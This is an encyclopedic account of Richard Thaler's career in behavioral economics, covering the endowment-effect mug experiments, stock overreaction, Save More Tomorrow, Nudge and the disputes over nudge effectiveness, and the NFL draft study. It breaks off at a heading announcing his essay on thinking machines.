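# Richard H. Thaler: career in behavioral economics and views on artificial intelligence

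## From graduate school to Cornell: the case against the rational agent, 1967 to 1995

Richard H. Thaler (born 1945) is an American economist at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. He is one of the founders of behavioral economics, which uses findings from psychology to explain economic behavior that standard theory gets wrong. The public knows him mostly for *Nudge* (2008), a book he wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about how the way options are presented influences choices. He won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2017. He has also commented occasionally on artificial intelligence, a field in which he claims no expertise. He began the work that won the prize at the University of Rochester in the 1970s and continued it at Cornell University until 1995. Most of it disputed the assumption in economic models that people are rational agents.

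### The rational agent and the billiard player

Thaler (2016) described the rational agent of economic theory in *Behavioral Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association. The agent has well-defined preferences and unbiased beliefs, chooses optimally given both, and acts mainly from self-interest. Choosing optimally takes unlimited brainpower to find the best option and unlimited willpower to stick to it. Economists also assume the agent solves hard problems as well as easy ones, so it is as good at working out how much to save for retirement as at deciding how many eggs to buy for breakfast.

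Few economists took this as a literal description. In the 1940s Richard Lester of Princeton asked the owners of firms how they set output and hired workers, and their answers did not much resemble the textbook calculation. Fritz Machlup replied that owners came close to the right answer by intuition. Milton Friedman gave this defense its lasting form in a 1953 essay, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. His example was an expert billiard player. The player does not calculate angles from formulas, but an observer can predict his shots very well by assuming that he shoots "as if" he did, because a player who could not make such shots would not be an expert.

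Thaler answers that Friedman's argument depends heavily on his choice of an expert as the example. Economic theory is supposed to cover everybody, and the standard theory of retirement saving is about the typical citizen, not just people with business degrees. Experts also stop optimizing when a problem is hard enough. Chess has no element of chance, so if both sides played perfectly, every game would have the same result. In games between grandmasters, white wins some, black wins fewer, and many are draws, so even the best players do not play as if they had solved chess.

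This makes the "as if" assumption unlikely to hold for hard decisions. But Friedman had said to judge a theory by its predictions. To show that economists' predictions fail, Thaler needed anomalies, meaning repeatable facts about behavior or prices that the rational-agent model does not predict. He had been collecting candidates since graduate school.

### Rochester and the list of stories

Thaler earned a BA from Case Western Reserve University in 1967, then a master's degree (1970) and a PhD (1974) from Rochester, according to his Chicago Booth CV. "I was not a great student," he said in *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), a Nobel Week interview for nobelprize.org. His thesis, under the economist Sherwin Rosen, was a market estimate of the value of saving a life, in effect the price people put on a small risk of death.

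He also put the question to people directly, using two scenarios that De Bondt, Pfiffelmann and Roger (2018) reproduce in *Richard Thaler*. In one, you have been exposed to a disease that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing you, and you say how much you would pay for the only dose of the antidote. In the other, researchers want volunteers to run that same risk, and you say how much they would have to pay you. A rational agent should name similar amounts. Thaler offered respondents a thirty-year interest-free loan so that lack of cash could not explain a low bid for the antidote. Many people said they would refuse to volunteer at any price. Overall, respondents demanded ten to a hundred times as much to take on the risk as they would pay to remove it.

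Other items on the list came from ordinary life, and Thaler (2018) describes three of them in his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges*. At a dinner party, he took away a bowl of cashews that his guests, fellow economics students, were devouring before the meal. They thanked him, though a rational agent can never gain by losing an option. Richard Rosett, the chairman of his department, had old wines that he had bought for as little as $5 and could now sell for $100. He drank them but would not sell at $100, and he would not pay more than $30 for any bottle, so a bottle seemed to be worth both more and less than $100 to him. When a snowstorm led Thaler and a friend to skip a basketball game for which they had free tickets, the friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid. People do reason this way, but in economic theory the payment should not affect the decision, because the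 money would have been gone either way.

Thaler kept adding to the list and telling the stories to friends, but he could not see how to turn them into publishable research.

### Why predictable error was different

Herbert Simon had proposed in 1955 that people "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. According to Thaler, economists usually answered the complaint that people are not perfect calculators by saying that such errors cancel out.

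Suppose the best saving rate for a group of households is 10% of income. If half of them save 5% and the other half 15%, every household is wrong, but the average is 10% and a model of optimal saving predicts the total correctly. If temptation instead makes each household save three percentage points less than the best rate, the average is 7% and the model still predicts 10%. In general, if each choice is the optimum plus an error, the model's prediction of the average is off by the mean error, *b*, however many people it covers. Anyone who knows the psychology well enough to tell the sign of *b* can predict whether the model will be too high or too low.

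The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, then at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, supplied the evidence that people err in predictable directions. People answer hard questions with rules of thumb, and each rule produces its own kind of error. When asked how common something is, people go by how easily examples come to mind. Most Americans therefore think that gun homicides outnumber gun suicides, because homicides get more publicity, though suicides are about twice as common. Simon's satisficers had added random error to the standard model, but these errors were systematic. Thaler calls finding this bias his first important breakthrough.

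By then he was an assistant professor at Rochester. From June 1977 to August 1978 he was a visiting scholar at the Stanford office of the National Bureau of Economic Research, close to the center where Kahneman and Tversky were spending the year. Kahneman, quoted in Social Science Space, recalled that behavioral economics took shape on the hill the two institutions share. Thaler (2015) dedicated his memoir in part to the health economist Victor Fuchs, "who gave me a year to think". In September 1978 he moved to Cornell's business school, where he became an associate professor in 1980 and a full professor in 1986.

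### Losses, accounts and willpower

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awards the economics prize, traces Thaler's program to his 1980 paper "Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice". "Positive" was Friedman's word for theory that predicts what people do rather than prescribing what they should do. In the paper, Thaler turned the list into a catalog of irregularities in consumer choice. He interpreted them with Kahneman and Tversky's ideas, above all prospect theory, their 1979 account of choice under risk.

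In prospect theory, people evaluate changes from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than their total wealth. Each extra dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. For small and moderate sums of money, losses weigh about twice as much as gains, according to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*. Loss aversion explains the paradox of Rosett's wine. Selling a bottle counts as a loss and buying one as a gain, so his selling price is far above his buying price. Thaler named this the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up a thing they own than they would pay to get it.

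Prospect theory left open which gains and losses people count together. Thaler addressed this question through mental accounting, the practice of treating money differently according to where it came from or what it is meant for. A family that has had an expensive night at the theater may skip a restaurant meal at the weekend but still go shopping for clothes, because the theater and the restaurant draw on the same mental budget and the clothes do not. A rational family would weigh all its spending together. Mental accounting also applies to the snowstorm example. Paying the expected price for tickets causes no pain, but staying home turns that price into a loss the buyer has to acknowledge, and driving through the snow puts that off.

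With Eric Johnson, Thaler tested one prediction he derived from this, that people mentally arrange events to feel as good as possible. If each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before, people should prefer winning $50 and $100 separately to winning $150 at once, but should prefer to combine two losses. Thaler reports that their subjects "soundly rejected" the hypothesis, because they preferred to keep losses separate too.

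To explain the cashews, Thaler worked with Hersh Shefrin, a colleague from Rochester. Shefrin recalls in *Economics Nobel Prize Recognizes Behavioral Transformation of Economics* that they were each other's first behavioral collaborators. Their 1981 model splits a person into a farsighted planner and a "doer" who cares only about present pleasure, and it treats the two as economists treat a boss and a worker. The planner can commit in advance, by putting the nuts in the pantry, or use guilt. Guilt works like a tax, making the doer eat less but also enjoy each bite less. Commitment avoids that loss of pleasure but is often unavailable or too rigid, so the model predicts a mixture of both. Other economists later preferred a simpler model by David Laibson and others, which Thaler concedes is easier to apply to new problems.

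### Coffee mugs

Critics had two standard replies to these findings. They said that the evidence came largely from hypothetical questions, which gave people no reason to think hard, and that most questions were asked only once, so nobody could learn from mistakes. They expected the anomalies to disappear with higher stakes and practice. Thaler thinks high stakes and practice tend not to go together, because people make the highest-stakes decisions least often. Households get good at buying milk because they do it twice a week, but they get very little practice at choosing a career or saving for retirement.

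The objection still needed an experimental test. Jack Knetsch and John Sinden had published a simple one in 1984, in which people were randomly given either a lottery ticket or a little cash and could then swap. If ownership made no difference, the share of ticket holders who kept the ticket and the share of cash holders who kept the cash would add up to about 100%. The actual shares were 82% and 62%. At a conference that year, the experimental economists Charles Plott and Vernon Smith said they would need to see the effect in a market, with chances to learn. Thaler spent 1984–85 with Kahneman at the University of British Columbia, where they were already working with Knetsch on what the public considers fair pricing. (In their telephone polls, 82% of Canadians thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm.) The three set out to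 test the effect under the conditions Plott and Smith had described.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) first ran a market for tokens with 44 Cornell students. They assigned the tokens a cash value that differed from student to student. Half the students owned a token and the others could buy one. Theory predicted 11 trades per round, and the three rounds produced 12, 11 and 10, so the students understood the rules and the procedure did not hinder trading.

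The experimenters then gave a Cornell coffee mug, which sold for $6 at the bookstore, to the student in every other seat. Everyone examined a mug, and owners and non-owners marked on a form the prices at which they would sell or buy. There were four rounds, with results announced after each, and one round picked at random counted for real money. Standard theory predicts that half of the 22 mugs will change hands, for the following reasons:

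1. Rank all 44 students by how much they like the mug. Call the top 22 mug lovers and the bottom 22 mug haters.
2. As long as a hater has a mug and a lover has none, some price leaves both better off. Trading should go on until the lovers hold all 22 mugs.
3. Where a student sits has nothing to do with liking mugs, so on average 11 lovers start out with a mug and 11 without. The other 11 mugs start with haters.
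4. Those 11 mugs have to move, and 11 is half of 22.

Luck in the seating can shift the figure, but not by much. With random allocation its standard deviation is about 1.7 trades.

The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades, which is 20% of the predicted volume. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would not pay more than $2.25 to $2.75. (Thaler's Nobel lecture gives $4.25 to $4.75 as the owners' figure, but in the earlier publications that is the range of the market price.) The gap did not shrink with practice. The standard reasoning fails at step 2, which assumes that the ranking stays the same whoever holds the mug.

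Later versions, at two Canadian universities, ruled out other explanations. In one, a random draw set the price, so nobody could influence it by bluffing.

| Mug experiment | Expected trades | Actual trades | Median owner's price | Median buyer's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell, four rounds | 11 per round | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $5.25 | $2.25 to $2.75 |
| Simon Fraser, price drawn at random | 14.5 | 6 | $5.75 | $2.25 |
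| Simon Fraser, with a group of "choosers" | 12.5 | 3 | $7.12 | $2.87 |
| British Columbia, price tags left on, with choosers | 19 | 1 | $7.00 | $2.00 |

The choosers provide the best evidence for loss aversion. They had no mug, and at each price they said whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Owners faced the same financial choice, since both groups would go home with either a mug or cash. At Simon Fraser the choosers' median was $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87 and less than half of what owners asked. The gap between owners and buyers therefore came mainly from owners' reluctance to give up their mugs, not from buyers' reluctance to spend.

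Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expect no effect when people hold goods for resale, as a shopkeeper does, and they found none with the tokens.

### Losing stocks and winning stocks

Most economists thought the stock market was the least likely place to find anomalies, because the stakes are high, trading is constant, and professionals are ready to profit from mistakes. Under the efficient-market hypothesis, which Eugene Fama of Chicago had formulated, prices already reflect what investors know, and nobody can use past prices to earn higher returns without taking more risk.

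Werner De Bondt, Thaler's first doctoral student, wanted to work on finance. The two started from an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky had asked people to predict students' grades. People made bold predictions from good evidence, such as a student's percentile rank in grades, but their predictions were almost as bold when based on a score on a test of sense of humor. If investors overreact to news in the same way, stocks that have done terribly for years will be too cheap and those that have done very well will be too expensive, and both sets of prices should later reverse. De Bondt and Thaler believed their 1985 paper, *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, was the first attempt to use a behavioral principle to predict a new market anomaly instead of explaining a known one.

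They took monthly returns on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1926 to 1982. At the end of every third year, sixteen times in all, they ranked stocks by performance relative to the market over the previous 36 months, put the 35 best in a winner portfolio and the 35 worst in a loser portfolio, and followed both for the next 36 months. On average, the losers beat the market by 19.6% and the winners trailed it by about 5%, a gap of 24.6 percentage points. With five-year periods the gap grew to around 40%, according to the chart that De Bondt and colleagues reprint. Thaler's Nobel lecture gives larger five-year figures that do not match that chart, with losers 46% above the market and winners 19% below.

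Some of the result fits the theory less well. The losers' gains were much larger than the winners' shortfall. A good part of those gains came in January, as late as five years after the portfolios were formed, and the psychology of prediction does not explain why they would come in that month.

Graduate students at Chicago were given the job of looking for a programming error in De Bondt's work, but there wasn't one. The serious reply was about risk, which is usually measured by beta, or how strongly a stock moves with the market. When a company's shares collapse, its debts do not shrink with them. If a firm has $100 of assets and $50 of debt, its shares are worth $50, and a 1% change in the assets moves the shares by 2%. If the assets fall to $75, the shares are worth $25, and a 1% change in the assets moves them by 3%. Past losers have therefore become riskier, and investors should expect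 to earn more on them. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991) cites an estimate by Ball and Kothari that the losers' betas exceeded the winners' by 0.76 after portfolio formation. If stocks return 8 points a year more than safe assets, that difference would justify a return about 6 points a year higher on the losers than on the winners.

De Bondt and Thaler had answered part of this in 1987. They found that the loser portfolio had a beta of 1.39 in months when the market rose and 0.88 in months when it fell. Because it gained more than the market in good months and lost less in bad ones, few investors would demand a higher return for holding it.

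Fama and French (1996), in *Multifactor Explanations of Asset Pricing Anomalies*, then replaced beta alone with three factors: the market, company size, and the ratio of a company's book value to its market price. The long-term reversal largely disappears in that model, which they read as consistent with rational pricing. Fama (1998), in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, concluded that the literature on long-term anomalies does not overturn market efficiency. Newer data have not settled the dispute. *The Death of the Overreaction Anomaly?* extended the series to 2003 and found a larger raw reversal than before, but no statistically significant excess return after controlling for the three factors.

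Both sides accept the pattern but disagree about what the factors measure. If small companies with low prices relative to book value are riskier in some way that beta misses, the losers' returns are fair compensation for that risk. But overreaction would also lower a company's price, making it small and cheap, so a model that includes size and cheapness would capture mispricing as well as risk. De Bondt and colleagues complain that Fama and French adopted the factors without a theoretical defense. The 1985 study is strong evidence that past returns predict later ones, but it cannot establish on its own that investors' mistakes are the reason.

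In finance, Thaler next studied closed-end funds, whose prices can be checked without a theory of risk. A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange, so anyone can compare its price with the value of its holdings. The two often differ. In 1991 Charles Lee, Andrei Shleifer and Thaler showed that the average discount on these funds moves with the difference in returns between small and large companies. Individual investors hold a disproportionate share of both closed-end funds and small companies, and the three economists concluded that the discounts follow those investors' mood. Merton Miller of Chicago objected, and the dispute ran to four papers in the *Journal of Finance*.

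### The column and the summer school

From 1987 to 1991 Thaler also wrote a regular column, "Anomalies", for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which the American Economic Association publishes for economists of every specialty. The first series had fourteen columns, many with co-authors, on subjects that included January stock returns, racetrack betting, wage differences between industries and foreign exchange. Kahneman and colleagues give the column's usual definition of an anomaly as a result that is hard to "rationalize", or that only implausible assumptions can explain within the standard theory. Readers could send in their own anomalies. The last column in the regular run covered the endowment effect and included a note denying the rumor that Thaler had run out of material. In 2025 he and the economist Alex Imas revisited the anomalies to see how they had held up.

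Each column was short and dealt with evidence on one puzzle, which suited readers who had not yet taken sides. Thaler has since said that he doubts he ever changed an established economist's mind, and that the profession changed because new people joined it. The Russell Sage Foundation, a New York funder of social science, paid for much of the recruiting. It supported his research from 1985 and, from 1992, a series of behavioral economics meetings he ran with Robert Shiller of Yale. It also supported a two-week summer school for graduate students that Thaler helped organize. The school first met at Berkeley in 1994, a year before he left Cornell for Chicago.

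## Chicago, retirement saving and Nudge, 1995 to 2014

Thaler joined the University of Chicago's business school in 1995. The university had long been a center of support for the rational-agent model, and the school's faculty included Fama and Miller, who had both disputed his findings on stock prices. In an old joke, an economist walks past a $20 bill on the ground because, if it were real, someone would already have taken it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Nobel Economist Reveals Why Economic Models Keep Failing Us* (2025), Thaler insists that he and his hosts came across a real $20 bill during his job interview at Chicago and that only he picked it up.

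Thaler and Fama played golf together, had offices near each other and argued for years. In *Interview with Richard Thaler* (Clement 2013), Thaler divided the efficient-market hypothesis into two claims. The first is that there is no free lunch, so nobody can reliably beat the market. The second is that the price is right, so a share costs what it is worth. His work with De Bondt on stocks that had performed poorly had challenged the first claim. In 2001 he and Owen Lamont challenged the second with the case of Palm, a maker of handheld organizers.

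Palm belonged to 3Com, which sold about 5% of Palm's shares to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, who would get 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, because the rest of 3Com could not be worth less than zero. After Palm's first day of trading, the two share prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $23 billion.

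When Thaler and Lamont presented the paper at Chicago, Thaler called the case the tip of the iceberg. Fama said it was the whole iceberg. Few Palm shares were on the market, and a graduate student who spent all his time borrowing them to bet on a fall made about $100,000, not $100 million. Thaler concedes that point, but asks why, if investors cannot multiply by 1.5, anyone should trust that the Nasdaq index was right at 5,000, eighteen months before it stood at 1,400. The Palm case proves that a price can be obviously and badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often prices are wrong when there is nothing to check them against. Thaler and Fama disagree less about practice. Thaler also thinks the market is hard to beat and says both would advise people to buy index funds, though he is a principal of an investment firm that looks for mispriced stocks.

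### Save More Tomorrow

Thaler had more influence on retirement saving. American employers were replacing pensions that paid a fixed benefit with 401(k) plans, in which employees decide how much of their pay to save. Many employees saved very little or never joined. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi of the University of California, Los Angeles, designed a plan for people who wanted to save more but kept putting it off.

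An employee who joins Save More Tomorrow agrees in advance to save more, usually starting at the next raise. This helps with self-control, because people accept a sacrifice more easily when it lies in the future. Each increase takes only part of a raise, so take-home pay never falls and the plan avoids triggering loss aversion. The saving rate goes up with every raise until it reaches a preset limit. Employees can leave at any time, but leaving takes some effort, so the same inertia that stops people from joining a savings plan keeps them enrolled.

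*Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) reported results from the first firm to use the plan. A financial adviser first recommended that employees save more right away. Those who refused could join the plan instead, and 78% did. Four-fifths of those who joined were still in it after the fourth raise.

| Average saving rate, % of pay | Before | 1st raise | 2nd raise | 3rd raise | 4th raise |
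|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Save More Tomorrow (162 people) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Took the adviser's advice at once (79) | 4.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Refused both (45) | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The employees who joined had been saving the least, and in a little under four years they were saving the most. But they chose to join, and an adviser sat with them and filled in the forms. The figures are therefore good evidence that the plan works for willing people, but little evidence of what would happen if an employer enrolled everyone. When employees elsewhere had to sign up for automatic escalation on their own, only about a quarter did.

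### Two pension laws

The obvious way to raise that share was to change the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Under automatic enrollment, an employer puts new employees in the savings plan unless they opt out, and only about 10% do. Thaler popularized the idea but did not invent it, according to InvestmentNews' *Thank Richard Thaler for that bigger nest egg*. His own contribution, with Benartzi, was automatic escalation. About three-quarters of automatic enrollment plans started people at 3% of pay, and employees could stay at that rate for years, including some who would have picked a higher one if required to choose.

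The US Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged employers to combine the two. Thaler testified for it and recalls persuading a Republican senator from Utah. He says that until then a default investment could not be one that might lose value, which ruled out shares. The act let employers enroll people, raise their contributions and invest the money in a sensible mix of assets, all by default. Employers who did all three were exempt from a burdensome annual test of whether their plan favored the highest-paid staff. The share of plans with automatic enrollment rose from 8.1% in 2000 to 58% in a later survey that InvestmentNews cites. In 2013 Benartzi and Thaler estimated that automatic escalation was adding $7.4 billion a year to American retirement saving. They multiplied 4.1 million participants by average pay of $60,000 and by an assumed three extra percentage points of saving. Later research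 has challenged that assumption.

Britain began automatic enrollment nationwide in 2012. Thaler calls its system close to his ideal, and about 90% of workers stay in. The minimum contribution later rose in steps from 2% to 8% of income without a significant increase in opting out. But the employer's share also rose, from 1% to 3%, so workers had more to lose by leaving.

### The argument of *Nudge*

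Thaler and Sunstein generalized from cases like these in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. In *Nudging and Its Discontents* (2026), Sunstein divides nudges into educative ones, such as allergy labels and appointment reminders, and architectural ones, such as automatic enrollment in free school lunches.

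The book's main argument is that nobody can avoid choice architecture, the way options are arranged and described to the person choosing. Thaler's example, in a profile by UBS, is the cafeteria at his business school, where the salad bar is the first thing people see. Some food has to come first, and whatever it is will affect what people eat. Similarly, a pension plan needs a default for employees who never return the form. Thaler and Sunstein therefore say the designer should pick an arrangement that leaves people better off by their own standards and lets them easily choose something else.

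They call this "libertarian paternalism". It is paternalistic because the designer tries to improve people's choices, and libertarian because people can decline. Thaler compares it to GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the driver free to choose the destination and ignore the directions. The cafeteria argument shows that somebody must choose an arrangement, but not that this person knows what is good for everyone else, which is why libertarian critics such as Riccardo Rebonato concentrate on the architectural nudges. Sarah Conly makes the opposite objection in *Against Autonomy*, arguing that governments should use more mandates and bans.

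The same techniques can hurt people. Thaler and Sunstein use "sludge" to mean friction that makes it hard for people to do what they want. One of Thaler's examples is a subscription that costs $1 a month for six months and then renews automatically at $30. Another is gyms that made members cancel in person during the pandemic, when they could not go in. He proposed a rule requiring that people be able to cancel a subscription the same way they signed up. The Biden administration adopted such a rule near the end of its term, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. Thaler also uses the term for government regulation that makes building slow and expensive.

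Thaler and Sunstein revised the book in 2021 as *Nudge: The Final Edition*. Thaler told Mounk, in *Richard Thaler on Why People are Much More Irrational than Economists Believe*, that he insisted on the subtitle to stop Sunstein from rewriting the book again.

Thaler and Sunstein favor prompted choice for organ donation, although many readers assume they favor presumed consent, which makes everyone a donor by default. Under prompted choice, an official asks people whether they want to donate each time they renew a driver's license, until they say yes. In the United States, their decision then has legal force. Under presumed consent, almost nobody opts out, but doctors still ask the family, who can refuse. The family learns only that the dead person never filled in a form, which is weak evidence of what he or she wanted. Thaler believes prompted choice saves more lives. He helped persuade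 the British government not to adopt presumed consent after the 2010 election, and says people blamed him when it adopted the policy years later.

### Testing nudges at scale

That government had also set up the Behavioural Insights Team, or "Nudge Unit", with Thaler's help. One of its first jobs was to rewrite the letters that tax collectors sent to people who owed money. The team tested many versions in randomized trials, including some that told recipients most people in their town paid on time. The best letter brought in about 5% more money than the old one and cost no more to send. The team also worked on a government subsidy for loft insulation, which had a take-up of only 1%. Homeowners told the team that their lofts were full of junk. A retailer then offered to clear the loft as part of the job, at cost, and take-up rose by as much as 500%. If take-up started at 1%, that increase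 would have brought it to at most 6%.

American nudge units later supplied much better evidence than individual successes. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial that two of the largest units had run, 126 in all, covering 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, or 8% over the control group. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33.4%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials make worse. If a nudge really adds 1.4 points and a trial measures it with a standard error of 4 points, the result will be statistically significant only if the trial happens to show a gain of nearly 8 points. If journals mostly print significant results, most published trials of such a nudge will greatly overstate its effect.

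The 1.4-point figure surprised most of the forecasters DellaVigna and Linos asked to predict it, though people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

A dispute over the academic literature on nudging also began in 2022. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and got an average of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. It found moderate publication bias but kept 0.43 as its headline figure. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged over several statistical models of the missing studies and got 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

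The title of the paper by Maier and colleagues can suggest a stronger conclusion than its results justify. The data supported an average effect of zero about as much as a nonzero one. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect was 0.11 and the data favored some effect by about three to one. The evidence was strongly against an average effect for nudges that only give information, but inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few cases where they expect large and consistent effects.

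Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages depend on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a bell curve centered near zero implies a large number of unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Even in the model of Maier and colleagues, the positive effects average 0.26.

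That number can't predict how well a new nudge will work, because nobody knows in advance whether the nudge will be one of the positive ones. The research-methods blog Data Colada also criticized the single average for mixing very different things. One study in the set found *d* = 3.08 for serving larger portions in a cafeteria. Many customers finished the dish, so their consumption hardly varied, and dividing by a very small standard deviation produced a very large effect. Measured by calories for the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. For a government considering a new nudge, the 1.4 points from the nudge units is a better guide than any of these averages, because it comes from a complete set of trials and doesn't depend on guesses about missing ones.

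### How much more people save

Defaults have held up best in this dispute, and retirement saving is their most famous use. They clearly change who joins a plan, but it is less clear that people end up with more money. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as the early research did, gives an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. Their long-run estimate is 0.6%. Adding automatic escalation to existing automatic enrollment increased saving by only 0.2% of income.

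Choi and colleagues give several reasons. Employees who had to sign up for themselves caught up over time. Many people changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and employees cashed out 42% of their balances when they left a firm. Escalation was also less popular than it had seemed. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler had reported that about 85% of people accepted it when it was the default, but in most of their plans they could count only those who had opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could see what happened when the increases were due, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third.

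Their sample is small, and acceptance is higher, around 60%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raises the gain from adding escalation to 0.9%, still far below the three points Benartzi and Thaler had assumed. Choi and colleagues would fix the weak point, job changes, by making old savings harder to withdraw and carrying a worker's saving rate over to the next employer.

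### Do nudges get in the way of reform?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on nudges, argue that the approach has distracted from systemic reform. They say it treats problems like climate change and poor retirement saving as failures of individual behavior rather than results of laws and incentives, which suits companies that would lose from stronger rules. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) cites Chater when describing growing doubts about whether such interventions can achieve much.

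Thaler answers that bolder laws usually fail to pass. When colleagues ask why he doesn't make retirement saving compulsory, he asks how many laws they have passed. He told Chicago Booth Review that automatic enrollment gets 90% of people, and "If you try for 100%, you get 0%". He also asks supporters of mandates whether they want to give more power to whoever is president, a question he says he put to them during Donald Trump's first term. Even competent governments make mistakes, and he regards the right to opt out as insurance against them.

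The insurance argument is stronger than the argument that bold laws are hard to pass. Some mandates do pass, including Social Security, which Thaler's critics cite as a model. The difficulty of passing such laws also doesn't rebut Chater and Loewenstein's criticism, because they think these laws are hard to pass partly because nudges are available.

Sunstein answered that charge in November 2026, in a reply to Trevor Jackson's essay in the *New York Review of Books*. Jackson had written that a decade passed without meaningful action on climate change or inequality while "a lot of calorie counts got displayed". From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations. He replied that the administration issued more than 2,000 regulations in that time, most of which were not nudges and many of which were strict. He wrote that nobody believes governments should only nudge,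 and that a person can support both graphic warnings on cigarettes and high cigarette taxes. He said there is no reliable evidence that nudges crowd out stronger measures and that he had never seen it happen in North America or Europe.

There is some evidence from experiments, though not from legislatures. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a green-energy default. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the default would achieve. This fits Sunstein's view that the two can coexist, provided nobody exaggerates what the nudge can achieve.

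### Machine-readable disclosure

A default works best when one option suits most people. It is much less useful for choosing a phone plan or a credit card, where the best deal depends on each person's usage. Thaler proposed making firms in these markets release their data. He and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan presented the idea in 2008 at a class organized by Edge, an online forum for scientists and other thinkers, under the title "Improving Choices with Machine Readable Disclosure".

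Firms would publish their full price schedules, including fees, in a form that software can read. They would also give each customer a file of their past usage. Suppose one phone plan costs $40 a month and another costs $20 plus $5 per gigabyte of data. The second is cheaper for anyone who uses less than 4 gigabytes, but few people know how much they use. A program with the price schedules and a customer's usage file can work out what last year's usage would have cost on every plan on the market and rank the plans.

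In a 2013 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Thaler and Will Tucker called such programs "choice engines". Travel websites already did something similar for flights, because they could get the fares in usable form. The government would only have to require disclosure of the data, without setting prices or deciding which plan was best. Private companies could then build the engines. Thaler later suggested that chatbots might do this job.

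## Misbehaving and the essay on thinking machines, 2015

In 2015 Thaler published *Misbehaving*, a memoir and a history of behavioral economics. The title is his word for acting in ways the rational-agent model rules out. One of its subjects is professional football, which he had studied to answer the old objection that high stakes and practice would make anomalies disappear. Teams employ full-time experts, spend millions of dollars on their choices and can see how each one turns out.

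### Expert judgment in the football draft

The National Football League allocates new players through an annual draft. Teams take turns choosing, and the worst team of the previous season goes first. Teams can also trade their turns, so one might give up the 4th pick for the 12th and the 31st. Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, used these trades to check whether teams value early picks correctly:

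1. They estimated the price of each pick from trades made between 1983 and 2008. Teams treated the 10th pick as worth roughly half the first, and the last pick of the first round as worth about a quarter.
2. They valued each player's first five seasons by what a team would have to pay a veteran who performed as well. Performance meant games started and selection for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game.
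3. They subtracted the player's actual pay. The league caps each team's total payroll, so money spent on one player is not available for another.

The surplus left after step 3 rose through most of the first round, whereas in an efficient market it would have fallen as steeply as the price. The average surplus was $1.02 million a season for first-round players and $1.17 million for second-round players, who cost far less to acquire.

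Massey and Thaler also found that a player turns out better than the next one drafted at his position 52% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. That figure understates teams' skill, because players chosen close together should be similar. Over the whole draft, earlier picks perform better, but teams value them as if the differences were much larger and easier to see. Massey and Thaler blame overconfidence, which tends to grow as experts collect more information.

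They advised teams to trade down, exchanging an early pick for two later ones. They checked 8,526 such trades that market prices would have allowed between 1991 and 2004. Trading down brought in 5.4 more starts a season on average and yielded more starts 74% of the time, usually with no loss of Pro Bowl selections.

Surplus still rose through the first round when Massey and Thaler doubled the value of the seven or so best players each season to account for teams picking early in the hope of finding a superstar. Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, found the same pattern in recent data but argued that teams look rational if they want an elite player rather than the most surplus on average. Massey and Thaler's study is strong evidence that teams overpay if they want the most performance for their money, but weaker evidence of overconfidence,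 because a team might knowingly pay extra for a small chance at a star.

### The answer to Edge

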